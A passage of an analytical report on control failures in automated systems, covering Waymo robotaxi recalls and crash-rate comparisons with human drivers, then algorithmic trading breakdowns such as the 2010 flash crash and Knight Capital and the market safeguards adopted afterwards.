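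California's freeway ban covers both passenger service and driverless tests. Rules the state adopted in April 2026 allow such partial bans, so Waymo could keep operating on city streets. Cruise, by contrast, had lost all its driverless permits. On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, and The Straits Times reports that the company is still working on a permanent fix.

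The failures were not identical. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at ramps, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and in the autumn they failed to identify lanes that cones, patrol cars or work vehicles had closed. Each repair may have removed the fault it was aimed at, which would support the teething view. But a road crew can close a lane in many ways, and if engineers have to learn each one from a car entering the closed lane, they are fixing a much narrower kind of failure than the kind that endangers the crew.

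Waymo listed 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, which is no obvious improvement. The fleet had grown in the meantime, and Engadget reported that the company expanded its service around Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, which should have reduced the earlier count. Among the Waymo cases, this is the best evidence for the structural view, because the failure recurred after several repairs by a company with every reason to get them right. The evidence would be stronger if anyone outside Waymo knew how many closures the cars had encountered.

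### Floodwater and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. The sensing therefore worked. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads for water that may be impassable.

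The same day, the company restricted where its cars could go, using maps and weather controls to keep them away from faster roads when floods were likely. It applied these limits to all 3,791 cars and said it was still developing a final remedy. In May it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The limits had evidently not kept every car out of the water, but they covered only faster roads, and the later floods may have been on other roads.

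This was a stopgap, as were the November limits on freeway driving. Both reduced failures by keeping the cars out of the situations that caused them, which protects people but doesn't show that the cars can now handle those situations. A company that counted such limits as repairs could report steady progress even if its cars drove no better. The limits also work only if someone predicts the hazard. Engineers can mark a road that floods every spring or a closure that the highway department has announced, but they can't mark a blocked drain or an emergency closure in advance.

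Recall 26E087 is the clearest support in 2026, at least so far, for the view that these failures are passing defects. On 8 May, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, stopped as signalled and waited. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once they had passed and the way looked clear, the car drove forward, though no one had waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. The crash seems to be the one in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal record from Austin, which lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no reported injuries.

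Waymo finished the update on 6 November and knows of no other collision with this cause. The fix is better than teaching the cars one more arrangement of cones because it is general: a stop signal should stay in force whatever hides the person who gave it. But a few weeks without a reported repeat is a short test. Waymo also took about four months to begin sending out the update, which started in mid-September according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The I-280 incident, which Potter dates to the day the update was completed, shows that obeying the police involves more than stopping for an officer at an intersection.

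### Remote staff

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistance staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that they piled up and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

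If 1,000 cars each need one 30-second confirmation an hour from remote staff, that is about 500 minutes of work, enough to keep eight or nine people busy. If a power cut causes each car to need a confirmation every five minutes, the same fleet needs 100 people. Few companies would keep that many on standby for a power cut. Remote assistance therefore works well when cars get into difficulty one at a time, but badly when a single event affects all of them.

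To fix the problem, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It said it had introduced the requests for human confirmation as a precaution when the fleet was small. The company thus dealt with overloaded human supervisors by having the cars ask them less often. Those who regard such failures as teething problems can see this as progress, since the cars needed less help than before. Those who think the problem is structural would expect the same change but worry about it, because people supervise each decision less as the fleet expands. The next large power cut will test the fix. CBS News also mentions that Waymo cars disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks, which suggests that citywide events remain difficult even when the traffic lights are working.

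Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis. The company reported to NHTSA two low-speed crashes in Austin that happened while an employee was driving remotely. In both, the person monitoring the car from inside had asked for help. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other scraped a barricade at a construction site. Two minor crashes cannot establish how risky remote driving is, but they show that human control doesn't guarantee safety when the driver sees the road through cameras and takes over a car already in difficulty. Better cameras and training might reduce such crashes, so these two don't clearly support either the view that control failures are passing defects or the view that they are a lasting problem.

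Federal officials have two other inquiries into Tesla's robotaxis, and neither has produced findings. One follows a petition alleging that the cars break speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the matter on 9 October, lists four reports and no crashes. The other concerns the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over the driving if the software and the remote staff both fail. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026), officials are examining how Tesla decided that the car meets federal safety standards, including whether it did so by treating some of them as inapplicable.

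### What is missing from a case report

An investigation starts from a known failure, so it can establish what caused the failure but not how often it happens. The record of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses is incomplete even as a list of failures. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the recalled fault across all its cities, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by early December, and Atlanta's schools knew of six. NHTSA considered other violations likely because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Some violations may have had a cause other than the recalled fault, and others were presumably not filmed.

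Surveys of US school-bus drivers suggest that human motorists also pass stopped buses illegally, about 40 million times a school year, or roughly once for every 80,000 miles that Americans drive. Waymo's 12 citations came within seven weeks, in which its cars drove about 15 million miles, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars appear to pass stopped buses illegally about one-fifteenth as often per mile as people do.

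The comparison is almost worthless, though. Bus drivers in the survey report every passing car, while a citation requires evidence and someone willing to issue it. The American total also includes long journeys on rural freeways, where there are no school buses to pass. Most of the known violations were in Austin, which had only part of Waymo's fleet, so the rate there must have been well above the company's average. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the company left the comparison out of its filing.

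A single crash in January 2026 raises the same problem. A Waymo hit a child who had run into the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records one injury and no deaths. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's reactions spared the child a worse injury. But NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might already have been going 10 mph there, and a model that starts both drivers at 17 mph leaves out that possibility.

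Manufacturers also write their own recall filings. The federal form has a space for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floods and freeway lanes. For school buses, it gave a full explanation elsewhere on the form. For freeway lanes, it joined two possible faults with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars on 18 May failed to recognise the roadworks and how many recognised them but gave other hazards priority. Engineers would repair those faults differently, and anyone judging whether the June repair worked would need to know which fault returned in the autumn.

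The most useful missing figure is how often the cars met each situation. Waymo's cars record their journeys, so the company could probably work out how many closed freeway lanes they approached. If they approached 1,000 in the spring and 5,000 in the autumn, then 13 incursions followed by 11 would mean the failure rate fell from 1.3 percent to 0.22 percent, which would strongly support the teething view despite the ban. If they approached 1,000 both times, three rounds of repairs would have barely reduced the failure rate.

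## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, though not how many closed lanes they approach. Anyone can therefore calculate a crash rate per mile and compare it with the human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same places. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

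| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The first two columns are calculated from the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, both of which Waymo publishes. For serious crashes, a 94.8 percent reduction equals 55 crashes avoided, so about 58 (55/0.948) were expected and 3 occurred. The counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault.

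### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where its cars operate. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

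NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to compensate, in effect counting every 68 reported crashes as 100. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696 over the same distance, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag crashes, which probably favours the human drivers because NHTSA requires companies to report all such crashes.

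The adjustment for location can matter even more. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles that its cars drive there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo's cars do 80 percent of their driving downtown, the weighted benchmark is 5.2. A Waymo rate of 1 crash per million miles would then be 81 percent below the weighted benchmark but 69 percent below the plain average. The weighting is reasonable, since taxis that work downtown should be compared with people driving downtown, but it makes the headline percentage depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen.

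The human benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is the right standard for judging whether Waymo's cars would reduce crashes if they replaced the current mix of drivers, but it is too low for judging whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

### Three serious crashes and at least two deaths

With only three serious crashes, chance could have a large effect on the rate. If such crashes happen independently, the 95 percent Poisson interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85 to 99 percent below the 58 expected crashes. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap, although the true reduction could be well below 95 percent. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and a fleet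 no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

The count may also be too low. Waymo calls a crash serious only if the police report does, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about a collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. A fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The total of three probably excludes this crash, because Waymo's (2026) figures to the end of March already implied three. But even ten serious crashes would be 83 percent below the benchmark.

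Deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes far more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND Corporation calculated how many. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To claim with 95 percent confidence that its fleet's death rate is no higher than human drivers', a company needs that chance to be at most 5 percent when r is the human rate. This requires at least ln(20)/r miles without a death, or about 275 million miles at the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

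At the end of June, Waymo was about 4 million miles short of 275 million. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it should have passed that figure in early July. But the calculation behind the figure assumes that nobody has died, and Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes.

The first of the two fatal crashes happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to a summary on SegmentFault, a Chinese site for software developers, a car ran at high speed into the back of a Waymo stopped at a red light, and the six-car pile-up killed one person. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing (2025) reports that an empty Waymo was turning right and, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off.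 Platform Aeronaut's copy of Waymo's federal filing lists the severity as "Fatality". There may have been a third fatal crash. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, mentions a fatal collision but gives no date, so it could be one of these two.

On these accounts, neither Waymo car made an obvious error. The test must still include both deaths, because the human rate includes crashes in which the driver was blameless. Two deaths raise the required mileage from 275 million to about 578 million. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027 if there were no further deaths.

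The national rate is a poor standard for city taxis, however, and it counts deaths, not cars involved in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, allows a closer comparison. It reports 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, on roads other than freeways, in the four urban areas where driverless Waymos operated from 2021 to 2024. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 15 percent.

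Even this comparison may favor Waymo, because the human figures include many fast suburban roads, where crashes are more often deadly. The fatality record is encouraging, but it does not yet establish that Waymo's cars save lives. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It cites a simulation in which its software replaced drivers in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But simulating known crashes cannot reveal new ones that the software might cause.

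### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving no other vehicle or road user | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

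Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was struck from behind 13 times and struck the car in front twice. Its rate of striking the car in front was 91 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of being struck was 40 percent lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

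A car can do little about a driver who isn't looking, so this pattern is partly to be expected of a good driver in ordinary traffic. But a car that brakes abruptly or stops where people don't expect it will also be hit from behind more often, and in both cases the record would show a Waymo struck by someone else. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked for signs of odd behaviour in the federal reports of all companies that operate automated driving systems (ADS). The automated cars were stationary at impact much more often than human-driven cars in sideswipes and at junctions, but not in rear-end crashes. This is some evidence that unexpected stops don't cause the rear-end crashes, although it does little to rule out hard braking by a car that is still moving.

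Jang compared the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so the analysis doesn't need mileage data and can include companies that keep theirs private. Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 incident reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with that sample. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which incidents counted as serious enough for police to record. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. These results agree with Waymo's figures for intersections and single-vehicle crashes. But a fleet could have smaller shares of these crash types and still crash more often, so the study cannot show that driverless cars are safer overall.

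The paper also shows how much the evidence depends on the way companies describe crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model recognised only 7 of these crashes from the companies' written accounts. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing and uses the contact records for the main result on rear-end crashes.

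The injury figures are also harder to compare because the driverless car is empty in about half of driverless crashes, so it has no occupants to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes analysed for severity and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless share to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are down by the same 82 percent as its injury crashes. This makes the airbag figure the more trustworthy of the two.

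### Checks by people outside Waymo

Waymo carries out the main analysis of its own safety, but it publishes the data behind the results, and journals have reviewed its methods. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that the methods reflect significant attention to making the comparison fair.

The IIHS study is the best independent check. The researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes on public roads, which left 736. They read each account and judged that a reasonable person would at least possibly have reported 22 percent of these crashes to the police. That group included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower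 than the human rate of 4.06 (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent).

The IIHS study did not correct for unreported crashes, and it compared Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas, without weighting for where Waymo's cars drove. The effect is clearest in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 76 percent lower than the human rate on the IIHS figures and 90 percent lower on its own. For all crashes that a person might report, the IIHS difference in the city is only 35 percent. Waymo's crash rate is still lower against this much tougher benchmark, but figures such as 82 or 95 percent depend on the benchmark and are not fixed properties of the cars.

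Insurance claims provide a different check because they depend partly on who was responsible for a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to generate about 75 and 25 claims over that distance, so the driverless rates were 88 and 92 percent lower. They were 86 and 90 percent lower than the rates for people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

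A person who drives into the back of a Waymo normally has no valid claim against it, so liability claims leave out many of the crashes that make up most of Waymo's record. The study therefore supports the idea that Waymo's cars seldom cause harm. However, it is not fully independent, and its injury result rests on only two claims. The 95 percent interval for that count runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as about 71 percent.

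Every crash rate in these studies, including IIHS's, uses Waymo's own count of its miles. Other driverless companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The evidence on driverless cars therefore comes from one company, possibly an unusually safe one, since a company with a poor record has less reason to publish it. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said that the present system of data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

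### What the rates leave out

The figures provide almost no evidence about freeway safety. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, and driverless Waymos didn't use them during the years that IIHS studied. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to analyse separately and focuses on surface streets, but it does not say plainly whether its total of 271.3 million miles excludes freeway driving. If the total includes freeway miles, which are easier, Waymo is comparing them with a benchmark for harder driving on surface streets.

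This would not change the main result much. If a fifth of the miles were on freeways and all the crashes happened on ordinary streets, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 819, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 78 percent. The omission matters more to the dispute over California's freeway ban, because a company cannot use crash rates from city streets to answer a complaint about its cars on freeways.

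Waymo also chooses where and when to drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars travel only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The benchmark accounts for the neighbourhoods where the cars drive but not for when they drive, because it uses annual averages. If Waymo keeps its cars off some roads during a storm, the human crashes on those roads stay in the benchmark. On the other hand, Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage by hour or weather that would show which effect is larger.

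Crash rates also leave out violations that don't end in a collision, and even some crashes. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so if one of its cars made two other drivers collide, the crash would not appear. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, which keeps the comparison fair, but neither rate includes the harm from these crashes.

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still handle closed lanes badly. Human drivers crash mostly through inattention, speed and bad judgement at intersections, and a system that monitors the road constantly avoids most of those crashes. Closed lanes and school buses require the system to apply unusual rules, so a low crash rate is weak evidence that it will handle them correctly.

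### Low from the start, or falling with experience

If control failures in driverless cars are passing defects, crash rates should fall as the cars gain experience on the road. A low rate alone would not show that experience makes them safer, because the cars might have been safe when the service opened, after years of testing, and improved little since.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has barely changed. An early study by Waymo's researchers, which Jang cites, found a rate 80 percent below the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, the rate is 82 percent below. The benchmark changed between the two figures, so a small difference means little. Teoh and colleagues note that their figure of 68 percent is close to the 64 percent an earlier study found for the Google test cars that preceded Waymo's. They conclude that the company has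 maintained its level of safety while expanding.

The trend in airbag crashes is less steady. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* gives a count for Waymo's first 21.2 million miles, and Waymo gives one for the first 71.1 million. Subtracting each count from the next gives the number of crashes in each period.

| Driverless miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
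|---|---|---|
| First 21.2 million | 5 | 0.24 |
| Next 49.9 million | 29 | 0.58 |
| Next 200.2 million | about 46 | 0.23 |

Whether the crash rate has improved depends on the starting point. The rate after 71.1 million miles is less than half the rate up to that point, a difference that chance alone would produce only about once in 1,000 tries. But this later rate is about the same as the rate over the first 21.2 million miles. That low early rate may have been luck, since it rests on only five crashes. The mix of places where the cars drove also changed. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, Waymo's analysis through the end of 2024 still left out Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo has also revised its methods, so the three rates may not be strictly comparable.

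The IIHS figures by year are weak evidence of improvement. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate hardly changed. But the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The falling crash rate that the Los Angeles Times reported may be partly due to a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. An analysis that counted crashes of every severity would show a fall after that date even if the cars had not improved.

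Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, looked for a trend in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that relies largely on news reports. They divided the number of self-driving incidents by the miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the p-value was 0.274, meaning a trend at least this steep would appear about 27 percent of the time if the true rate were constant. A real improvement could easily go unnoticed in these data, because the database recorded only zero to four self-driving incidents a month and its monthly counts barely matched the collisions that companies had to report to California (the correlation was 0.12).

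The same study assumes that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, because they have no commercial reason to. Waymo's school-bus fault is a counterexample, since a software update introduced it. In the paper on insurance pricing, Jang treats every release as a change in the risk, so a good record with last year's software is only partial evidence about this year's. Waymo combines all its releases in one total because, it says, dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable statistics. That was a strong reason at 20 million miles, but it is weaker now that the cars have driven about 100 million miles in six months, on top of the 170.7 million that Waymo reported through December 2025.

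Waymo's cars may still be learning even though their overall crash rate has held steady. Waymo moved into new cities during this period, and keeping the rate level in unfamiliar places may require learning. Better software can also do little to prevent crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes, or 10 if the doubtful cases count. Halving that number would reduce total crashes by only 4 to 8 percent.

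## Trading breakdowns and what the safeguards changed

Driverless cars have covered enough miles for anyone to calculate a crash rate, but there is no comparable figure for trading programs because serious breakdowns are rare and firms seldom publish the errors they catch in time. Most of the evidence comes from a few serious breakdowns that regulators reconstructed trade by trade.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

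On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) took nearly five months to work out what had happened. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins its account with one large sale of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

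At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The company was Waddell & Reed Financial, according to a New York Times summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly. The company used a program with one instruction, to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, it had used both human traders and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

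The instruction to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume works if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. If 50,000 contracts are traded in one minute, the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program tries to sell 9,000, even though no new buyer has appeared.

Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. But they don't hold large positions for long, and after accumulating about 3,300 contracts they sold some 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Soon they were passing contracts among themselves, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Meanwhile the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning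 to $58 million.

The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, told the US Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. By the regulators' figures, that would be about 70 percent of the fall in the final 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The exchange's system pauses trading if such a chain would move the E-Mini more than 6 points in either direction. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market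 then reopens with an auction.

Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the sell program was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. So the size of the sale alone cannot explain the crash. Buyers had briefly disappeared, and the five-second pause seems to have given some of them time to return. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single episode can't rule out that prices would have recovered without it.

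The pause covered only futures. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or a catastrophe. Each firm had good reason to stop, but when many did so at once, sellers of some shares found almost no buyers. Firms that went back to trading by hand could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. Some sell orders were filled at stub quotes, absurd prices such as one cent that firms posted only because the rules required them to quote something. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had taken place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

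CME Group (2010) said that its automatic controls had "operated as designed". In another document, it said that futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME Group was defending its own product, but the regulators' timeline supports its account for many individual shares. The main fund that tracks the S&P 500, however, recovered soon after the futures did.

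Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether fast traders behaved differently during the crash, using the exchange's record of every E-Mini trade in the main trading hours from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They used only the three days before the crash to classify accounts, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the classification. They then compared these traders' buying and selling with price movements, second by second.

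High-frequency traders kept much the same trading pattern while prices were falling, but slower traders who do similar business changed theirs. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on that day or any other, which was far too few to absorb 75,000. In an earlier version of the study, dated May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available prices ahead of everyone else.

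This result counts against the teething view. The fast programs apparently behaved as they did every day, and the sell program followed its instruction, so the crash resembles what Perrow called normal accidents, which can happen without a broken part. A defender of the teething view can reply that telling a program to ignore the price was itself a mistake, and an easy one to correct. The study covers completed trades but not the orders that traders withdrew, and finding no significant change in a test on 16 accounts does not prove that nothing changed.

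### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's failure had a simpler cause. Knight had stopped using a program called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded until the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of its software, which left Power Peg with no way to stop once an order was filled. Knight did not test whether the program still worked after the change.

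In July 2012 Knight installed new code to handle certain orders from small investors. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Knight's system generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes the firm bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

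The 97 emails that staff left unread before the opening described the error as "Power Peg disabled", which named the program responsible. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

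The malfunction lasted 45 minutes rather than half a second, and people at Knight were watching and acting for much of that time, but they had no way to stop the losses before they understood the fault. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Almost every step in this failure had an obvious remedy, as the teething view predicts. The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. But the firm had already had a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too. The SEC criticised it for making only "changes designed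 to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Waymo's successive repairs for closed freeway lanes could be criticised for the same reason.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within a year, the firm had merged with a rival. The market as a whole fared better than Knight, which bore most of the loss because exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks.

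### How the safeguards work

Regulators had begun to change the rules before Knight's failure, and they went on changing them for years afterwards.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands on single US stocks | A stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock pauses for five minutes |
| US market-wide circuit breakers | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | All share trading stops, for 15 minutes at 7 or 13 percent and for the rest of the day at 20 |
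| Pre-trade limits at brokers | An order would break a limit on price, size, credit or capital | The broker's system rejects it before it reaches an exchange |
| Kill switch | Someone at the firm, or a monitoring program, uses it | The firm's unfilled orders are all cancelled at once |

A price band blocks trades too far from a stock's recent average price. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, they can normally trade only between $95 and $105. Smaller companies have wider bands. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value in a day, but it can't drop to one cent in a second. The bands, which US exchanges introduced in 2013, replaced a 2010 rule that halted a stock only after it had traded at a bad price. Regulators also banned stub quotes in late 2010.

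Market-wide circuit breakers existed long before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but they did not trigger that day because the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent and the first threshold was 10 percent. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7 percent and switched to the broader S&P 500.

The SEC adopted its rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010, and the rule had applied to Knight for about a year when Power Peg started. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC then brought its first enforcement case under the rule against Knight.

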